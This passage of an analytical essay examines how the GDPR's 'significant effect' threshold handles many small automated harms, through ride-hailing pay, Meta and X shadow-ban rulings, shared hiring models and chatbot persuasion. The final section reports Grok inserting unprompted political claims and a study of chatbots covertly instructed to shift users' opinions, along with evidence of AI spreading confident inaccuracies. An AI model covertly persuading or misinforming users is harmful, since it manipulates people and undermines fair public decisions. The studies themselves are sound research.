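Prices are harder to treat this way, because a firm can calculate each one from scratch without keeping a score. An older Italian case gives customers some support. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) describes a car-sharing service that set personalised rates based on its users' habits and characteristics. In January 2018 the Garante found that the service processed personal data, did so by purely automated means, and aimed to profile people or analyse their habits.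 It fined the company €60,000, and Italy's Supreme Court upheld the decision in November 2021. None of the three findings concerns how much extra anyone paid. But the case arose under Italy's version of the 1995 directive, which focused more on profiling than Article 22 does, so it only modestly supports a driver who complains about pay today.

In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that had supported the Dutch cases, sent Uber a legal demand to stop using algorithms that vary drivers' pay from trip to trip, alleging that they had cut drivers' incomes. It threatened a collective action in the Netherlands. A court hearing that action would have to decide whether to assess the pay for each trip or the system's overall effect on a driver's earnings.

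### A politician's lost audience

Social networks also make repeated small decisions about individuals. In a shadow ban, a user can still post, but the platform makes their account or posts less visible, often without telling them.

Tom Vandendriessche, a right-wing Belgian member of the European Parliament, posted several images that Meta, Facebook's owner, considered breaches of its rules. They included pictures of the Dutch and Belgian folklore figure Zwarte Piet in blackface, and photographs of a Nazi book burning, posted without comment. Meta removed posts and recorded "strikes" against his page. In February 2021 it imposed further sanctions, including limiting how many people saw the page's unpaid posts. Meta said it lifted this restriction at the end of the year.

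The Ghent Court of Appeal (Hof van beroep Gent, 2024) first considered whether the sanctions were solely automated. Meta said a human reviewer had made the final decision each time, but it could produce evidence for only one sanction. The judges therefore concluded that the others had involved no human.

They found that removing posts and placing warnings on the page had no legal effect on Vandendriessche and did not significantly affect him. The shadow ban did significantly affect him, they found, because it greatly reduced his reach and Facebook is a very important medium for a politician. His posts reached an average of about 54,400 people in January 2021 and about 2,700 in March, a fall of 95 per cent.

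BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* infers that the court thought a handful of removed posts too few to matter. That is plausible, but the judges gave no reasons for their conclusion about the removals, and it is unclear whether fifty would have been enough. They did not have to decide, because Meta had already added up the violations. Meta said it imposed the ban because of the page's history of violations and the number and seriousness of its strikes. The court could therefore assess a single sanction that affected every post for more than ten months.

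The court accepted that Meta needed automated decisions to enforce its contract with users, which is one of the exceptions in Article 22. But it found the ban unlawful because Vandendriessche had no way to contest it or have a human reconsider it. It also found that Meta had breached its duty of good faith under Belgian contract law, partly because Meta never explained how many strikes led to which sanction or why the ban lasted so long.

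The removals were also unlawful, even though they fell below the threshold. Meta's privacy policy did not mention automated decision-making, and the court held that the GDPR requires firms to disclose every form of it, whatever its effect. If that is right, small automated decisions have more protection than Article 22 suggests. But the duty to disclose is worded almost the same as the right to an explanation, which the Amsterdam appeal judges had limited to Article 22 decisions a year earlier. Another court could well limit the duty to disclose in the same way.

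### The loss that did not count

Vandendriessche also claimed that the ban had never really ended. The Hof van beroep Gent took the following figures from an expert's report he had submitted.

| Period | Average number of people reached per post | The court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 89,345 | No ban yet |
| March to December 2021 | 4,614 | Ban in force |
| 2022 | 24,284 | No ban proved |
| January to August 2023 | 21,199 | No ban proved |

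In 2022 Vandendriessche's posts still reached 73 per cent fewer people than in 2020. The court provisionally accepted in an interim order of October 2022 that a ban was still in place, but changed its mind in its final judgment. Meta had shown that in early 2021 it changed Facebook to display less content about social and political issues to everyone, which could explain at least part of the fall. The judges thought that Vandendriessche could easily have tested this explanation by collecting figures from fellow party members for the same years, but the figures he supplied for four other politicians covered only the last months of 2023.

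A very large loss therefore did not count, because he could not link it to a measure against him. If the platform-wide change did cause the loss, it presumably also reduced the audiences of many other politicians. The harm would then be diffuse, and none of them could point to a decision about their own page.

The court applied the same reasoning to his damages. He had claimed €91,696.20 for advertisements he bought to reach his own followers. The court awarded €26,779.03, the cost of those that ran during the ban, plus €500 for the harm to his reputation from two unjustified warnings. It added up many separate advertising bills after identifying one unlawful measure that had caused them all.

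### Five days out of X's search results

A much shorter restriction met the threshold in Amsterdam. On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral researcher, shared a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for images of child abuse. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. Software at X, formerly Twitter, flagged the post, and X stopped showing his account and posts in search results. X did not tell him, and he learned of the restriction when other users said they could not find him. On 16 October X reviewed the case and lifted the restriction, which it accepted had been a mistake.

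Mekić asked X for his data and for an explanation of any automated decisions. X argued that there had been no automated decision, because humans had set the parameters of the detection system. The Amsterdam district court rejected this argument on 4 July 2024 because, before the review, no person had taken part in deciding to restrict his particular account (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). This reasoning fits poorly with the ICO's payment-card example, where a rule set by a human meant there was no separate decision. The cases may differ because X's software had to assess what a particular person had written.

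The district court gave two reasons for finding that the restriction could significantly affect Mekić. First, he used the account to promote himself professionally, so lower visibility affected his job prospects. Second, the possible consequences were serious. If X had reported him to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse images, he might have faced a criminal complaint in the United States and been refused entry.

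The second reason seems weaker. X denied having reported him, and the same judgment found too little evidence that it had, so the court was relying on the possibility of a report. The EU authorities' guidelines allow this, but Austria's highest administrative court would probably have asked what the restriction had actually done to him. Without the threat of a report, the case depends on five days of lower visibility for someone who used his account for work, and a user who didn't need to be found for work might have lost.

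Mekić won a separate case on 5 July, in which the size of the effect hardly mattered. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had broken its contract with him as a paying subscriber. X had also breached Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict the visibility of content. He received the $1.87 he had asked for. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that Article 17 contains no general exception for minor measures. He adds that Mekić's restriction was fairly easy to detect, since anyone could type his name into the search box. A user whose posts appear lower in other people's feeds would find it much harder to prove a restriction.

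### The appeal over X's records

The district court's GDPR ruling required X to hand over information from an internal system called Guano, which logs every action taken on an account in chronological order. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X offered some information on condition that Mekić sign a non-disclosure agreement. He refused, and the court declined to lift the penalty.

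X also appealed against the order itself. By then it had released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, arguing that the full text would reveal trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and ruled on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court reviewed them section by section and rejected most of X's objections, because X described general risks and could not say how showing these labels to this user would help anyone evade its systems. The court allowed X to withhold employees' names and to replace the exact times of automated actions with dates, since the times might show bot operators how quickly X's systems react.

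ICTRecht presents the appeal as a dispute about access to data and trade secrets, and reports no ruling on Article 22. By that account, the appeal neither strengthened nor weakened the district court's view that a five-day restriction can be a significant effect. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), of the University of Amsterdam, had raised the right to an explanation in an expert opinion for the appeal, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*. They argued that users cannot contest a claim that their account broke the rules if they are not told when or why.

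The appeal judgment may still do more for people who complain about the cumulative effect of many small decisions than a ruling on the threshold would have. A dated log of every action on an account is close to ideal evidence for someone who suspects that a platform has repeatedly demoted their posts, and X can no longer withhold it by citing trade secrets in general terms.

### When small effects add up

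No court in these cases laid down a general rule about accumulation, but the results fit this one fairly well. A court can count the accumulated effect on one identifiable person if a single controller caused it and the person can name a single measure behind it. In the notation used earlier, the court then compares *T* with the sum of the measure's effects on that person, not with each effect separately. The measure can be a sanction, such as Meta's ban, or a system that the firm applies to the person continuously, such as Foodinho's score.

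The shadow bans support this less strongly than they first appear to. Vandendriessche lost about 95 per cent of his audience on a typical post, so the effect was large from the first day, and its ten-month duration made a serious restriction worse. His case does not show that a judge would add up many losses that were each almost unnoticeable. The Dutch ruling on ride matching and the Italian rulings on riders' scores are closer to that situation, because a single match or rating has so little effect.

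### A driver who loses two per cent

Suppose a ride-hailing driver would normally earn £15 a trip, and the app pays two per cent less. The driver loses 30p on each trip. At 80 trips a week, the loss is about £300 after three months, which is below *T* if *T* is £1,000, the invented figure from earlier. Over a year of 50 working weeks, the loss is £1,200, which is above *T*. Whether the loss exceeds *T* therefore depends on the period the court considers, and none of these rulings sets one.

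The driver's total loss grows with every trip, but it stays at two per cent of income. A judge who considers how much poorer the driver is will eventually see a four-figure loss, while one who considers how far the driver's circumstances have changed may reply that the driver still has 98 per cent of the usual pay. The second judge might decide differently for a driver who barely covers the rent. The rule therefore lets a driver put the total before a court, but does not guarantee that the court will find it significant.

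The way in which the app takes the two per cent may matter more than the amount.

| How the driver loses the money | Can a court count the total? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The app deducts it from a fare already agreed | It may not need to, since each deduction affects a contractual right | Ola's deductions |
| A setting on the driver's account lowers every offer | Probably, because there is one controller and one measure | Vandendriessche's shadow ban |
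| The app prices each trip separately, and this driver's offers come out lower on average | Perhaps, if the court treats the pricing system as the measure | The 2023 appeal on upfront pricing |
| The firm cuts every driver's fares by the same percentage | Probably not, because it has made no decision about this driver | Facebook's change to political content |

In the third case the driver also has to prove the loss. Suppose that, after allowing for distance and time, fares still vary with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. The standard error of the driver's average over *n* trips is then

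30 / √*n* per cent.

For 1,000 trips the standard error is about 0.95 per cent, so a shortfall of two per cent is a little over two standard errors, just about enough to suggest that chance is not the explanation. The driver still would not know why the app paid less, and would need other drivers' fares to know what was normal. Vandendriessche's claim for 2022 and 2023 failed because it lacked that kind of comparison.

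Suppose the driver makes the same 1,000 trips through five competing apps, 200 on each, and again loses two per cent on every app. The driver's total loss is the same, but each firm has caused only £60 of it, or £240 over the year. Article 22 applies to each controller's own decisions, so every firm can truthfully say that its effect on the driver is slight. The loss is also harder to prove, because with 200 trips the standard error rises to about 2.1 per cent and the shortfall on any one app is indistinguishable from chance. The driver could show a loss by pooling the records from all five apps, but would then have no single firm to hold responsible for it.

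There are two ways around this. If each app deducts money from an agreed fare, the Ola ruling suggests that every deduction qualifies by itself, however many firms are involved. If all five apps rely heavily on a fraud score from the same outside company, the *SCHUFA* judgment may make that score the decision, so the driver again faces one controller and one measure. Neither applies if the five firms only use similar software. Job applicants can be in much the same position when employers buy the same hiring software.

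## Hiring software used by many employers

Automatically rejecting a job applicant usually meets the effect threshold. Regulators treat losing the chance of a job as a similarly significant effect, and both the EU AI Act and US state laws on consequential decisions list employment as an area they cover. Hiring is therefore a good test of what the threshold leaves unmeasured even when it applies.

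### The UK regulator's study

Employers often don't notice that the rules on solely automated decisions apply to them. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, gives the full account of the regulator's talks with more than 30 employers from March 2025 to January 2026. Many of these employers had probably mistaken solely automated decisions for decision support.

Employers tended to use the software before an applicant had met anybody, mainly for graduate schemes or jobs that attract many applications. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places. The software might score a CV, an interview transcript or how someone plays a game.

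The employers generally argued that a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the study, describes a manager who sees every applicant's answers next to a red, amber or green rating. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green applicants, reviews some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. The same process therefore falls inside the rules for some applicants and outside them for others, as in Binns and Veale's example of the bank.

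Some rejected applicants have no such rights because their rejection does not count as a "decision". Application forms may begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. The ICO's *Key findings* treats a rejection on this basis as only the result of a fixed rule, as with the payment card in the regulator's draft guidance. Someone who ticks the wrong box by mistake loses the job just as someone with a red rating does, so the size of the effect does not determine whether an applicant has these rights.

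The study is better evidence of how employers go wrong than of how often they do. The employers volunteered, and the ICO examined their procedures but did not audit them or track what happened to applicants. The study also cites a survey in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely, but that survey comes from Zinc, which sells background checks.

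The ICO wants employers either to give applicants the legal safeguards or to have a person properly consider each applicant. Both remedies work within one employer's process, so an applicant would not learn from either that the same software had also turned them down at nine other firms.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each reject 80 per cent of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If they all use one model that gives identical results, the chance is 80 per cent. The table also includes a middle case, in which five employers share a model and the other five decide independently.

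| | All independent | Five share a model | All ten share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each employer's rejection rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Interviews offered in total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People with no interview | 107 | 262 | 800 |
| Average interviews per person who gets any | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10 |

The employers send out 8,000 rejections in every case. The size of each decision's effect and each employer's rejection rate also stay the same, so an inspector who visited the firms one at a time would find no difference. Only the number of people who receive the rejections changes. Each rejection has an effect *e* above *T* in every case, so comparing *e* with *T* cannot reveal this change.

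Algorithmic monoculture means that many deciders rely on the same or similar models. It can lead to outcome homogenisation, where the same people get the same answer everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) links the two with a "component-sharing hypothesis" that outcomes become more homogeneous as systems share more components, such as training data. Under this hypothesis, ten vendors with different products could produce something close to the right-hand column if they had all built on one general-purpose model.

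The idea of algorithmic monoculture goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which is mainly about the harm to employers. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is also available to the other firm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain assumptions, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own judgement. This can happen because, when both use the algorithm, the second firm chooses from the same ranking as the first, with the same mistakes, rather than from an independent one.

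In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argued that one firm's arbitrary rejection of an applicant is not a serious wrong in itself, because other firms will judge the person differently. The rejection becomes a serious wrong when the same arbitrary rule shuts the person out of a large part of the job market. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they claim that such "systemic exclusion" is unfair even if overall accuracy is high. Creel has since proposed that firms add some randomness to their screening so that a person with an unusual profile occasionally gets through.

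### Four million real applications

The best evidence from actual hiring concerns pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which covered 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models did not recommend about 42 per cent of applications, and the employers probably rejected most of those without further consideration.

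Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendations. Of those who applied for ten, 4 per cent got none. If each position had used an independent model with the average rejection rate, these figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. This comparison is rough, since people who apply a lot may choose harder positions. But Bommasani and colleagues allowed for each position's rejection rate and still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied for than chance would produce, however many applications they had made.

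One likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any further application within 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect an applicant's other applications for most of a year. Some employers also shared a model, though few applicants encountered the same model at two companies.

Because the software always gives the same output for the same input, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had 495 pymetrics models assess 939 applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models, so nobody was shut out of every job. But people apply for only some jobs. When the researchers limited the choice to jobs linked to a person's real applications through other applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had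 been independent, ten would have been enough.

### Language models that read CVs

Each pymetrics client partly shaped its model by choosing which employees the model learned from. Models vary less among employers that paste CVs into a general-purpose language model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) began by testing whether such models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

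The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model drawn at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. However, all the firms in each simulated market advertised the same job, so some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to it. The models are also old by now, but more accurate models tend to share more errors, so there is little reason to expect better ones to disagree more.

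Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, used more recent models and a design closer to a controlled experiment. They tested ten open models from ten developers, each in two versions: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the post-trained model, which the developer has turned into a usable assistant. They gave each model a vacancy and two invented candidates and had it choose one to call back. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, but left the qualifications unchanged. Each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations.

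The base models systemically excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates, and the post-trained models 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase in agreement probably came from the post-trained models giving more weight to skills and degree subjects, which employers would want. But post-training also made the models 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older candidates, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. Exclusion rates for the post-trained models ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups, mainly because of age. An audit of any one of these models might find a small age bias and pass the model, without revealing that its competitors had the same bias.

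### Shared merit or shared error

Ten employers may reject someone because that person is a weak candidate for all ten jobs. Good recruiters working independently would often agree too, so the 11 per cent in the example is an unrealistic ideal, and some correlation between employers' decisions is a sign of competent hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that a shared model need not leave more people without work. The number of jobs determines how many people miss out, and the model affects only who they are. If the ten employers have ten jobs each, 100 of the 1,000 applicants get jobs, whether 893 people were interviewed or 200. If the employers had 30 jobs each, the 200 people who passed a shared screen could not fill all 300, and the firms would have to look further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness requires giving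 everyone a chance when some candidates are better qualified, and they point out that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many that interact.

Kim and colleagues found some support for this in a second simulation, in which each firm had one job to fill. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got employers they liked better, because the highest-rated applicants could choose among several offers. But the firms did worse and hired fewer of the best candidates.

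The argument about the number of jobs seems right about total unemployment, but it is less reassuring about whether the same people keep losing out. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to respond to recent work and new qualifications, so that people can move up the list. The pymetrics models used only game results, which no new qualification would have changed for 330 days.

To tell shared merit from shared error, one needs a measure of merit that does not come from the models. Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairs of CVs and jobs by hand, and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates the problem, because people make mistakes as well. Write a model's rating as *q* + *ε* and the human rating as *q* + *h*, where *q* is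 the applicant's true quality. The measured error is then

*ε* − *h*,

and *h* is the same for every model. Even if the models' own errors *ε* were completely unrelated, human ratings that were equally noisy would produce a correlation of 0.5.

Statistical corrections can also hide errors that models share. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model gets a question wrong for the same reason, the question looks hard and the shared error no longer counts as excess agreement. Similarly, an applicant whom every model rejects will look weak,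 even if the models share an error.

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicant quality. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment were almost perfectly consistent with each company deciding independently. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the correlation comes from the shared vendor, because the experimenters had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, which left few differences in merit for the companies to agree on.

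The experiment by Bone and colleagues is more convincing on this point. If ten models mark down the same CV when its graduation date changes, a difference in skills cannot be the reason. But the experiment covers only race, gender and age, and most ways of misjudging a person involve none of these.

Employers could test directly whether a shared model's rejections are mistaken by hiring a random sample of the people it rejects everywhere, hiding the scores from their managers, and comparing their work with that of recommended colleagues. If the two groups did equally well, the rejections were shared errors. Few employers would volunteer for this. A cheaper test would be to let rejected applicants replay the assessment games a week later, since a score that changes a lot in that time is a poor measure of merit.

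### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law may offer a way to hold the software's supplier liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the HR software company Workday in 2023. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026), Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him.

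Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and the employer cannot justify it, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Mobley therefore does not have to show that any decision was solely automated. His difficulty is that the federal statutes apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs he applied for.

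In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If employers delegate their traditional task of screening out applicants to another company, that company can be liable for discrimination just as they are. The "draws strongly" test in *SCHUFA* instead concerns how closely a customer follows a score, but in both cases the supplier's responsibility depends on what its customers do with the product. The judge ruled only that the allegation was plausible, and whether employers delegated the task remains in dispute.

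On 16 May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, so that other applicants could be told of the case and join it. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

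Workday is now trying to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November, in which the company opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability and asks the judge to decertify the age collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that:

- the three disputed features came from two different companies, learned from different data, and work only if a customer switches them on;
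- for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that any of the features scored or screened them;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on causation;
- applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people join such a case after employers reject them, so their accounts cannot show whether the software made rejection more likely. The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, and without it they will struggle to prove that older applicants did worse.

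Workday also says that its role can be judged only job by job, and the pymetrics data partly support this. Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which US regulators usually become concerned. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11 per cent of them, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An overall average can therefore hide discrimination in particular jobs. But if every applicant had to bring a separate case about each job, hardly anyone could afford to sue, and no court would consider the rejections together.

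Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Even if Mobley eventually wins, discrimination law will help only people whose rejections are connected to a protected characteristic. If ten employers' models gave an applicant lower scores for playing a game too cautiously, the applicant would have no discrimination claim against the vendor. Under Article 22, the applicant could at best contest each rejection separately with the employer concerned.

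## Chatbots that persuade and misinform

Someone whose opinion a chatbot has slightly shifted probably does not know that it happened and, unlike a rejected job applicant, has no decision to contest. Any harm appears only in the combined effect on a great many users. Chatbot conversations are therefore a good test of how the law treats diffuse harm. They also raise the factual question of whether such small influences add up at all.

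### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could instruct its chatbot to favour one side much more discreetly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

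The researchers built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instruction limited the chatbot to arguing at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. After eight weeks, one of these two groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view.

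| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Yes-or-no support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the yes-or-no figure | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

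The covert effect on the index was just statistically significant. The one-point shift was not, so the true figure could be zero.

Covert persuasion did poorly partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

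The treated group also rated the service as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make the effort easier to detect.

### Do small influences add up?

Velez and colleagues found no evidence that small covert influences accumulate. Their weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point and no clear upward trend. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

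This is good evidence that a hidden instruction in an ordinary chatbot does not produce a steady stream of influence. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a steady stream, because the two thirds being compared differed by only about one conversation each.

Open persuasion is far more powerful, but its effects fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI models with human persuaders in typed conversations, mostly about British policy. The models moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with AI increased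 the average donation by about 21p, while a conversation with canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years increased it by about 7p.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects.

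A simple model shows what fading does to accumulation. Suppose a share *r* of any shift in opinion survives each month, and a person has one conversation a month, each with the same effect *e*. The total approaches

*e* + *re* + *r*²*e* + … = *e* / (1 − *r*).

If the effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months by the same proportion each month, *r* is about 0.826, and the total levels off at about 5.7 times the effect of one conversation. An underpaid driver's losses, by contrast, keep growing with every trip because the driver does not recover the earlier losses.

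The model probably overstates accumulation. If each conversation added 12.9 points, the total would approach 74 points on a 100-point scale, which is implausible, so later conversations presumably have less effect than the first. But an effect that fades can still matter if it is renewed shortly before people vote. In an analysis they ran after seeing the results, Velez and colleagues found a covert effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, about three times the overall figure. They caution against treating this as causal, because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group.

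### One point among ten million voters

Suppose ten million people vote on a yes-or-no measure, and a chatbot raises support for it by a net one percentage point. The number of votes that change is

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000.

Each vote that moves from no to yes changes the margin by two, so if 1 per cent of votes move, a measure that would have lost by 49.6 to 50.4 per cent passes by 50.6 to 49.4.

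No individual voter could show a significant effect, because the chatbot raised each voter's chance of voting yes by only one percentage point. A bad credit score can also slightly raise the chance of being refused a loan, but each extra refusal leaves somebody without a loan, while the 100,000 voters each voted as they wanted to at the time. If anyone was harmed, it was the people on the losing side, or the public as a whole, which lost a fair vote.

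The figure of 100,000 rests on several assumptions:

- **The estimate is right.** The confidence interval from the experiment runs from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000.
- **The chatbot moves the whole electorate in one direction.** In the experiment it argued against each person's own view, so the shifts went both ways. A company that wanted the measure to pass would push everyone towards yes, which does little to people who already support it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but did not increase it. If only opponents move, and they are half the electorate, the gain is 50,000 votes.
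- **Everyone uses the chatbot as much as the participants did.** The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.
- **Survey answers turn into votes.** Nobody in the experiment was voting on basic income, and no campaign was arguing back. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections.
- **No other chatbot pushes the opposite way.**

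Most of these make 100,000 look too high. It could be too low if, for example, a developer has specially trained its model to persuade. The choice of model may also matter. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

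The experiment does not support the fear that chatbots are causing large, unnoticed shifts in public opinion, but Velez and colleagues write that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

Proving such an effect would be very difficult. The yes-or-no estimate came from 2,566 respondents and had a standard error of 1.36 points. A similar experiment would need about 37,000 respondents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of one point. After a real election, there would be no randomly chosen control group.

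### Careless speech

A chatbot can also spread false beliefs without anyone intending it to. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call this "careless speech" in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They use the term for output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a speaker does not care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar. A language model predicts likely text, so in their view it tells the truth only incidentally, when its training favours the true answer.

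They worry less about obvious inventions than about subtle mistakes and oversimplifications, which can convince experts as well as laypeople. They expect these errors to degrade knowledge over time and to homogenise it, because models favour whatever appears most often in their training data. They say the harm is hard to measure and does not fit neatly into existing legal categories such as defamation, privacy or discrimination.

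One proposed remedy is a legal duty on providers to align models with reliable sources and represent a wider range of them. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this would include being open about training data and building fact-checking and confidence scores into outputs. The duty would apply whether or not any one user had suffered a significant effect.

Some evidence now supports part of the claim. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in their conversations and found that participants could hardly tell true from false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard inaccurate ones felt they had learned just as much. Kim and colleagues found that different models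 often make the same mistakes, so asking a second chatbot may not help much.

Other evidence suggests that chatbots can leave people better informed. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. They argue that the effect on public knowledge depends on what AI replaces. Someone who would otherwise have read a misleading campaign leaflet may be better informed after talking to a chatbot that makes a few mistakes.

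These studies show that people often fail to filter out errors, which is a necessary part of Wachter and colleagues' argument, but they do not show that shared knowledge is getting worse. To test that, researchers would have to track chatbot users' knowledge over several years, ideally comparing them with people who do not use chatbots. Such people are getting harder to find, and they would still read articles and talk to colleagues influenced by the same models.

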